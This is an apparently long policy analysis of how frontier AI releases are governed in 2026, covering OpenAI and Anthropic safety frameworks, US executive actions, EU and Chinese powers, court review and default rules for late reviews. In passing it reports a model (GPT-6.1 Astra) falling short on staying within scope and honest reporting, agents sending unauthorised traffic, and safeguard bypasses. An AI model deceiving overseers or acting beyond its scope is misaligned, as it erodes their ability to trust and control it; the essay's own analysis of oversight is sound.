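The GPT-6.1 Astra case is weaker evidence that OpenAI follows rules set in advance. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, referred to a "bar" for staying within scope and reporting honestly, but the Preparedness Framework sets no such bar. It treats deception as a subject for further research and as possible evidence that a model is misaligned, and does not specify how much deception would stop a release. Outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether OpenAI held the later GPT-6.2 Astra to the same standard.

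OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate protections for research, internal use and external release. ITHome reports that OpenAI also requires *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable, and that it accepts slower releases as a result. If OpenAI publishes the safety cases, outsiders will be able to compare its standard from one model to the next.

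### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause development. Its original 2023 policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required it to "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy required specific safety and security measures for each capability level.

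Version 3.0 ended that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Two months earlier, its framework had received the highest grade of the twelve, so a high grade did not mean that the commitments would last.

Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot control the total risk. It argued that if it paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also replaced fixed safety levels with a general requirement for a strong argument that a model is safe, because it could not describe the right tests and safeguards far in advance.

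Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself. He still preferred that Anthropic withdraw its commitments openly rather than break them silently later. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* rejected the suggestion that little had changed, arguing that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on other companies, it could have written that condition into the policy.

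Anthropic may be right that the world would be no safer if it paused alone while rivals continued. But competition was easy to foresee in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when a rival is about to overtake. The critics are right that a promise which lapses under that pressure gives outsiders much less to rely on. Anthropic could have kept pausing as the default and listed the exceptions, for example by stating what evidence about a rival would let it continue.

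The new policy relies more on public goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". In April, the company reported that it had met two of them by launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Outsiders can track whether Anthropic meets these goals, but missing one would not stop a release.

### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's framework has an explicit exception for competition. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm the rival's release and judge that relaxing its own rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

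Those conditions are fairly strict for a voluntary policy, but OpenAI can take rivals into account without meeting them. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. As more capable models come out, the group could accept weaker safeguards for OpenAI's next model without any announcement. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

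Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has included an appendix of commitments related to competitors since version 3.0. Anthropic aims to follow its stricter industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

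Such clauses show what a company fears, but whether they are wise depends on how rivals respond. OpenAI has since asked for common rules instead. On 30 November, it proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies are not at a commercial disadvantage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026).

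### Why a sincere promise may not last

Economists call a plan *time-inconsistent* if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one to follow when the time comes. A company that promises to hold back a dangerous model immediately earns the trust of customers, staff and regulators, but gives up nothing until the model is ready. By then it already has much of that trust, so even managers who made the promise sincerely may want to break it.

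Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day and a written rule requires a 30-day hold (both figures are invented). Keeping the rule would cost the company $300 million, ignoring any sales it recovers later. A company interested only in profit will break the rule if fines, lost customers and damaged reputation would cost it less than that. If outsiders would notice only half of all breaches, the cost of being caught has to exceed $600 million to deter the company.

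Publishing a release rule is the easiest way to make breaking it more damaging to the company. A company that breaks a public rule will find it harder to convince people that it will keep the next one, which matters more if it expects to release many more models. But the damage is small if readers cannot agree on whether the company broke the rule, as with Astra. Publication also does little to stop a company from openly changing the rule, as Anthropic did.

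An outside audit makes breaches easier to detect, provided the auditor can see the logs and publish unfavourable findings. An auditor could check whether a developer had stayed within the invented policy's limit of 2 successful attacks in 100, but could only offer an opinion on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

A developer could back its release rules with a contract to pay a large sum if it opened the next stage before an outside tester had approved it. An insurer would be a better partner for this contract than customers, because it may have to pay for any damage, while many customers want the model early.

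Liability gives a developer a reason to avoid harm whether or not it has written a rule. Published rules could strengthen that reason, because a victim's lawyers could use a broken rule as evidence of carelessness. But the developer's own lawyers might then advise it to publish fewer or vaguer rules.

A company can also make its rules harder to change at the last minute. It could state that a weaker rule would apply only to models whose training begins after the change is announced, or would take effect only six months after the announcement. The company could still correct a bad rule, but it could not suddenly weaken the rule for a finished model that customers are waiting for. An emergency exception would be reasonable if someone outside management had to approve it.

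### Which laws bind a developer to its own text?

California's SB 53 is the most direct example of a law that can make developers' safety promises binding. Stelling and colleagues explain that it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework covering both internal use and public release of their models. The state can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

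The fine is small compared with the value of a major release. In the invented example, the $1 million fine equals less than two and a half hours of sales. But a finding that the company broke the law could hurt it more than the fine, by alarming customers and helping people who sue it.

SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework without state approval, but section 22757.12 requires it to publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. Penalizing developers for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague ones. A company risks a fine if it promises to roll back a release after 3 successful attacks in 100 and then fails to do so, but it risks very little if it promises only to respond "as appropriate".

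The legal duty under California's SB 53 may not cover a company's best-known policy. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The compliance document is therefore the better starting point for learning what California can enforce.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it could not have constrained either Astra decision. The important provision in state measures such as the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 is any penalty for a developer that departs from its framework, because a duty to publish the framework lets outsiders read the rules but gives the developer little new reason to follow them.

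The European Union gives developers less freedom over what they write. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have duties under the EU AI Act, and they can show that they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. Signing is optional, but the Act's duties are mandatory, and Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover. The Code therefore binds a developer to its own framework less directly than SB 53 does, but it does more to prevent developers from writing frameworks that promise almost nothing.

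## Who decides whether a release goes ahead?

No US law requires a developer to get approval before it releases an AI model, so the decision formally belongs to the company. But in June 2026, the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to restrict a third. The government published no standard for either decision, and neither company had a clear way to challenge the decision about its models.

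A decision right can include several powers. Someone with the power to *advise* can recommend a hold, which the developer may ignore. The power to *delay* lets them stop the next stage for a fixed time, and a *veto* lets them stop it for as long as they like. A delay that they can renew without limit amounts to a veto. The power to *reverse* lets them close a stage that is already open. At OpenAI, for instance, the Safety Advisory Group can only advise, while the board can reverse the chief executive's decision.

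### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to count as *covered frontier models*, after consulting other officials.

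A participating developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The 30-day period comes before the trusted-partner stage, so the order sets no minimum or maximum time between that stage and public release.

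Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block launches. If officials are still testing on day 30, the developer may go ahead. Formally, the order lets the government advise and, if the company agrees, delay a release briefly.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. The criteria cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside them.

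The order has no penalties, but companies that decline to take part may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for clients of the law firm Skadden.

Under the order's best-known clause, nothing in the section on frontier models may be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. The clause is narrower than many summaries suggest, because it only stops officials from using that section to create a licence. It does not forbid them to use other laws, and a later clause expressly preserves agencies' existing powers, one of which the government used ten days later.

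### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it received an export-control directive on 12 June, about three days after it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The directive required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign-national employees.

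Export controls usually govern what leaves the country, but US rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Few AI companies know their users' nationalities. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers to consider whether they now need controls to check nationality.

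The letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a bypass, presumably of the models' safeguards. A bypass could justify a fast response, since any attacker with an account can use a public model whose safeguards are broken. But AISI had found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, so if a bypass were reason enough on its own, almost any model could be suspended. The case for suspension depended on how easy this bypass was to use and how much harm it allowed. The public never learned the government's assessment of either, and Anthropic's statement suggests that the company did not know it that evening.

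The remedy was also poorly suited to the danger. American criminals could use a bypass as easily as foreign ones, and a ban on foreign employees could keep some of the people who understood the model from fixing it. The most likely explanation is that export law was the quickest tool available.

Anthropic later restored access in steps, starting with Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and eventually made its Fable models available to the public again. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same letter could have stopped very little beyond the company's own further distribution.

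### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. It had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as possible. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* collects these statements.

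The delay lasted about 12 days, well under the order's 30-day limit, although agencies had not yet finished the framework that included this limit. OpenAI could legally have refused the request. Its public disappointment suggests that the request changed its plans, but doesn't show whether it complied out of fear, to keep good relations, or because it found the concern reasonable.

### The framework that the government did not publish

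In early July, the US government was discussing voluntary release standards with AI companies, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), which cited the Financial Times. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that a final version was close by the end of July, but that outsiders still did not know how the review would work, which models it would cover, or whether it was truly voluntary. In August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the framework was complete.

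A month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework. Conner (2026) reported the same in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October, and listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House appears not to have published the framework by early December.

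Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass or fail them, and attackers could learn which methods officials worry about. But the government could tell companies how long the review lasts, which official is responsible, and how to contest a finding without revealing any test questions.

Secrecy also favours companies already included in the discussions. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had seen the framework while open-source developers had largely been left out, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published. A small developer planning to release weights most needs to know the rules early, because it can't withdraw the model after release if it gets the rules wrong.

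The table compares the four events by the protections a company would normally expect.

| Event in 2026 | Rule | Deadline for the government | Standard of proof | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Voluntary cooperation | Up to 30 days before the trusted-partner stage | Classified benchmark for covering a model; none for stopping it | The order creates no enforceable rights |
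| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export controls | None known | None published | Limited court review |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | A request | None known | None published | OpenAI could refuse |
| Framework, August | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

On 29 September, the administration added a second voluntary arrangement, a one-page accord with six companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and board oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for an independent board committee's first review by 31 January 2027. The White House did not say the auditor could stop a release.

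### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner, who wrote both the Center for American Progress article and the later one on open questions, argues that the government's steps together create a licensing regime, though he concedes that no single step does. In his view, the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He also sees the suspension of Anthropic's models as an implicit threat to every other developer.

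He is most worried about abuse. With secret rules, a president could name one political party as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other, or hold back a company's model while a favoured rival released its own. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February over whether to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Outsiders could therefore reasonably wonder whether another developer would have received the same letter.

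The administration's case starts from what the models can do. Anthropic had said in April that Claude Mythos Preview was too risky for general release without better safeguards. In the order, the president wrote that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" requiring coordinated action. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the American lead. Early access gives agencies time to probe a model before anyone can misuse it. Agencies also know about threats that no company can see. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

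"Licensing" seems too strong a word for what is publicly known. Under a licensing system, releasing without approval is illegal, and OpenAI broke no law by planning an open launch. Two interventions in one month are also weak evidence of a permanent system. Still, a company that has watched a rival lose two products in one evening has good reason to ask the government first, so the government probably has something close to an informal veto over releases by the largest developers.

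A licensing law would protect developers better in some respects. It would normally specify what the applicant must prove, how long the agency has to decide, what reasons it must give and where the applicant can appeal. In June the government gained much of the influence of a licensing authority without accepting any of these duties, which is a stronger complaint than that it intervened at all.

### Can the government judge the models?

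An official who delays a release needs to know whether the model is dangerous. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has a budget of $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads (an assumed figure), employing 33 of them would leave almost nothing for computers.

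The government hired a director for the centre in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also the centre's acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

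Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

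People who can design a test and interpret the result are scarce. Money for running tests is probably not the main constraint, since even AISI's long simulated attacks are cheap. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. An agent asked to book a flight may book the right one and still make a serious mistake on the way, which an evaluator finds only by reading every step it took.

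The NSA, not CAISSI, decides which models the executive order covers. It has far more staff and money, so it can make up for some of CAISSI's weakness on hacking. But much of its work is classified, so it cannot easily replace a civilian centre that publishes its findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs out of faith in an institution when they could have verifiable evidence. For much the same reason, they should not have to take a government's decision to stop a model on faith.

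### Who should hold which power?

None of the possible decision-makers is good at everything.

| Holder | Information | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Best: staff, logs and unpublished tests | Low, because the company profits from release | Minutes to hours | To the board |
| Board | Mostly what management reports | Somewhat higher, but directors serve the company | Days to weeks | To shareholders or whoever appoints directors |
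| Outside evaluator | Whatever access the company grants | Depends on who pays and who can dismiss it | Days to weeks | Mainly its contract and reputation |
| Government agency | Secret intelligence, plus access to the model if the company cooperates | Independent of the company, not of the president | Hours to order a stop, weeks to test | To the legislature and, within limits, the courts |
| Court | Evidence that the parties bring | High | Days for an emergency order, months or years for a full case | Written reasons and appeals |

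Courts are well suited to deciding whether an agency followed its own rules, but not whether a model is dangerous. An outside evaluator can have excellent information about a model and still be unable to act on it. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, so an evaluator without a protected contract can at most advise.

The developer should always be able to stop its own release, since it can act within minutes. Deciding how many other people should be able to stop it is harder. Suppose three reviewers examine the release from the earlier worked example. Each detects a dangerous model 70% of the time and raises a false alarm over a safe one 10% of the time, and their errors are independent.

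| Rule for stopping | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models missed | Value if a stop is permanent | Value if a stop lasts only until the false alarms are cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, acting alone | 10% | 30% | +53 | +62 |
| Any one of three | 27% | 3% | +59 | +82 |
| At least two of three | 3% | 22% | +66 | +68 |

One worried reviewer should be able to delay a release but should need others to agree before blocking it permanently. If three reviewers can each veto a release permanently, they will reject more than a quarter of safe models, so a majority rule is better for permanent stops. Letting any one reviewer object is much better when a stop only gives time to investigate.

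The last column assumes that an investigation clears every false alarm and that each safe model it delays adds a further loss of 3. Real reviewers are also not independent. If all three read the same company report, they will tend to miss the same things, so adding reviewers helps less. Giving them different information would help, for instance the usage logs to one and the results of outside attacks on the filters to another.

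Governments would fit into this scheme fairly easily. An agency could immediately impose a short stop based on secret intelligence, but would have to convince someone else before extending it. In June, by contrast, the same officials could apparently start, justify and end the suspension, and nobody outside the executive branch had a set role in any of those steps.

### Named people, tested stops and two clocks

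*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while stopping can still change the outcome. The paper argues that every frontier developer should publicly answer three questions: who inside the organisation can say no, and who is accountable for saying yes; who outside checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

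An adequate answer must name a person, give the date the arrangement takes effect, and include a number that others can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stop that the organisation has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that it has done neither. The invented policy at the start would fail the first requirement because it gives the decision to a committee of five, and the last because nobody has tested the promised cut-off.

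Before anyone acts on a major decision, a written record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the company could still undo the decision. The public would see a summary naming the decision's owner, while an outside supervisor would read the whole record, including the objectors' names. Junior staff could then object without risking their careers. If the outcome was bad, reviewers would also judge whether the owner had answered the warnings in writing. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, as when a surgeon keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

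The supervisor would work inside the company with an employee's access, an arrangement Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators. Two features go beyond those promises. All the laboratories would contribute to a fund that pays the supervisor, so no company could cut off the salary of a supervisor who criticized it. The supervisor could also halt any action on a short, published list, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. Concerns would go first to a named senior person, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

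The developer would also publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review that it had defined in advance. There is no natural ratio between the two times, since a review's length doesn't determine its quality. Publishing them is meant to reveal what the paper calls *review debt*, which builds up when a company starts on the next model before it has assessed the problems found in the last one. In May, for example, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the agents later involved in the Hugging Face attack, but they understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

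In August, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical capability. It began rolling out the model 27 days later, in September. Some of the checking no doubt started earlier, and OpenAI did not publish how long the model took to build. If outsiders had both the checking time and the build time for Astra and its successors, they could at least see whether the time for checking was shrinking.

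Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for publication at first, which one laboratory can do alone without slowing down or revealing how its models work. A contract would later give the supervisor the power to stop a release, and a law would have to follow because a company facing a costly stop could withdraw from the contract. This order is sensible, but the first step leaves out the power to stop a release, which would matter most in a dispute, so a company could publish an impressive list of names and still overrule everyone on it.

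The evidence is also modest. The paper supports its design with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to aircraft flight recorders, but its authors chose and classified these themselves, and they call them "principles, not proof". Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. Their test is still useful for comparing arrangements. The executive order does fairly well on one point, because it makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models it covers. The government actually used a stop in its 12 June directive, but gave no public reason.

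### The European Union and China

The European Union's regulator, the European Commission, has clearer powers but uses them later in a model's life. Developers do not need its approval to launch a general-purpose model. Under the EU AI Act, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training computation reaching 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the law presumes systemic risk.

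The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself, including through an API or the source code. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can fine a developer that refuses, and the developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

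Compared with the American directive, this process has a published standard and a known route of appeal. It is probably also much slower, because the Commission may first have to request information, run an evaluation and hear from the developer. Under European law, the Commission can reverse a release but has no general power to veto one before launch, which suits hosted models better than open-weight ones.

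China comes closest to giving regulators a veto before launch. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, regulators treat a completed filing as a condition of launching a major chatbot. A 2024 technical standard sets unusually specific thresholds for the assessments. People check a model's answers to at least 1,000 sampled questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse.

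Those figures make clear triggers, since two inspectors reviewing the same answers could reach the same result. But the tests mainly concern political and other forbidden content, so a model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into networks. The filing rule applies to services offered to the public in mainland China and was not designed to control weights that a Chinese company publishes for developers in other countries.

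Britain has no comparable power. AISI tests frontier models before release with developers' voluntary cooperation. Levi and colleagues consider this arrangement more institutionalised than the American one.

### What can a US court do?

Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. A president who wants to stop a release must therefore find the power in an older statute or in the Constitution. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. An order requiring developers to get permission before releasing any AI model would face the same objection.

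Export controls are harder to challenge in court, because Congress did pass the law that authorizes them. That law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action. If the 12 June directive rested on that act, as seems likely, Anthropic would have had to argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the decision was unreasonable. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security.

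Still, the Constitution may entitle a company to more explanation than Anthropic received. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) involved a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to sell its wind farms near a Navy site. A federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before losing its property. It is uncertain how far that applies to an urgent suspension of an AI model, because in real emergencies courts allow the government to act first and hear objections later.

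Developers could also invoke freedom of speech. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel found that requiring export licences for encryption source code unlawfully restrained speech in advance. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. A published paper or readable source code would probably get stronger protection than a file of weights or access to a hosted model, but no settled rule exists for either.

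*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a free-speech case, offers a useful model for emergency powers. The Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship procedure and held that a censor must, within a short, fixed time, either allow the film or go to court itself. The censor must then prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. Courts may never apply this standard to AI models, but Congress could adopt a similar one.

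Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. He describes two pending bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. A good emergency power would specify who may use it and on what evidence, and would make extending a stop harder than starting one. Under a 14-day limit, for example, the government could have acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the evening of 12 June. To extend the stop past 26 June, it would have had to show a judge, in secret if necessary, why this bypass was worse than those in other companies' models.

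## What should happen when the authority does not decide in time?

A deadline changes little unless the rules also set what happens if the authority misses it. The authority is whoever has the right to decide, which may be a government agency or a company's own committee. Reviewers may run late because they are short of staff, because the model is hard to assess, or because nobody wants to sign the decision. Once the deadline passes, the developer needs to know whether it may open the next stage.

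### Five possible defaults

| If the authority has not decided | Who feels pressure to act | How the authority can abuse it | How the developer can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release goes ahead | The authority | Refusing on the last day without finishing the review | Submitting late or sending a thin file |
| Nobody outside gets the model | The developer | Stalling | Blaming the authority for its own delays |
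| Present users keep the model and others wait | The developer, but less | Stalling, with fewer complaints | Enlarging the present stage |
| The model returns to an earlier stage | The developer and its users | Closing a service by doing nothing | Using the threat to its customers to hurry reviewers |
| Another body decides | The first authority, if it wants to keep control | Leaving unpopular cases to others | Running out the clock to reach a friendlier body |

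Releasing a model by default when time runs out presses officials to decide, because one who misses the deadline may later have to explain why nobody looked at the model. But a developer can exploit the default by sending its usage logs on day 28 of 30, or by answering a question with thousands of unsorted pages. Several developers can also overwhelm an office without meaning to. If the office can finish two reviews a month and three models arrive each month, one model a month will eventually be released unreviewed. An official who expects this may refuse a model on the last day, or attach a long list of conditions, to stop the default from taking effect.

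Under a default hold, an authority can block a release by stalling, without ever giving reasons. Even honest officials have a motive to stall, because the public will blame them for approving a dangerous model but will seldom notice a safe one that nobody got to use. The hold also gives the developer a strong reason to file early and answer questions fully, but that reason weakens once a first stage is open and bringing in money. The developer may also expand the current stage without a decision, say from 50 organisations to 5,000, until it covers most of what the next stage would allow. A hold therefore has to freeze the current stage's limits as well.

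Returning the model to an earlier stage makes sense where the permission depended on evidence that goes out of date, such as results from weekly test attacks on the filters. If the tests stop, nobody knows whether the filters still work. Returning the model to an earlier stage is a poor response when the authority itself is late, because officials could then shut down a working service by doing nothing.

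Passing the decision to another body can resolve a deadlock. The second body needs its own deadline and default, or the case will just wait there instead. It also needs people who can understand the case.

### When release is the better default

Suppose the deadline passes in silence. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, given that silence. Let *L* be the loss from releasing a dangerous model and *D* the cost of holding a safe one. Default release then loses *p* × *L* on average, and a default hold loses (1 − *p*) × *D*. Release is the better default only when

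*p* < *D* / (*D* + *L*).

With invented values of *D* = 10 and *L* = 400, the limit is 10/410, or 2.4%. At a 2% chance of danger, the expected loss is 8 from release and 9.8 from a hold, so release is slightly better.

The limit depends heavily on which stage comes next. If the next stage is a hosted service that has few dangerous functions and that the developer can close within a day, *L* might be only 100, and the limit rises to 9.1%. If the developer would instead be publishing the weights, *L* might be 4,000, and the limit falls to about 0.25%. A single default for every step of a release is therefore hard to justify.

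The formula gives equal weight to a loss to the public and a loss to the developer. It also assumes that someone completes the review correctly during the hold. If the hold ends in a release without further checking, it only postpones the harm.

### Silence as evidence

The formula's *p* should be the share of dangerous models among those with late reviews, which is probably higher than the share among all models because reviewers probably take longer over models that worry them. Suppose 2% of models are dangerous, and reviewers run late on 60% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 12 dangerous ones and 196 safe ones would have late reviews, so about 5.8% of the models with late reviews would be dangerous.

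| | Dangerous | Safe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models submitted | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Reviewed in time | 8 | 784 | 792 |
| Late | 12 | 196 | 208 |
| Loss if late models go out | 4,800 | 0 | 4,800 |
| Loss if late models wait | 0 | 1,960 | 1,960 |

Of the 208 models whose reviews run late, 12 are dangerous, so the risk given silence is 5.8%. That is well above the 2.4% limit, so a hold is now the better default. With these numbers, a hold becomes better once reviewers are about 1.23 times as likely to run late on a dangerous model as on a safe one.

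A missed deadline can also be evidence that a model is safe. If reviewers recognise most dangerous models within days and spend the remaining time on paperwork, they might run late on only 10% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. A model whose review is late would then have a 1% chance of being dangerous, and default release would be better. Some delays have nothing to do with the model. The US government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days, longer than a 30-day review, and a civilian testing office whose staff were on unpaid leave could have missed its deadline on every model. An authority should therefore record why it is late, since the reason affects how worrying the delay is.

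The choice of default also changes how often reviews run late. In the example, a default hold loses its advantage if officials relax and review more than 49% of safe models late, instead of 20%. It also loses its advantage if, under default release, deadline pressure cuts the share of dangerous models reviewed late from 60% to below 24.5%. This second threshold assumes that hurried reviews are as accurate as unhurried ones, which the record of drug approvals gives some reason to doubt. Both changes are possible, and nobody has measured these rates for AI models, so an authority that adopts either default should publish how often it runs late and what it eventually found in each late case.

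The loss from holding a safe model also grows the longer the hold lasts. If each 30 days of delay adds a loss of 10, a hold in the example is better than immediate release for up to about 73 days. If releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of only 100, the limit is about 18 days. This growing loss is the main argument against an unlimited hold, even for someone who thinks the authority's silence is a bad sign.

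### What the bills in Congress provide

The clearest example of default release is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first deploying them, and again after substantial modifications. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which it could extend only once, by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Developers would generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before deploying, but they could deploy if the government failed to finish the review in time.

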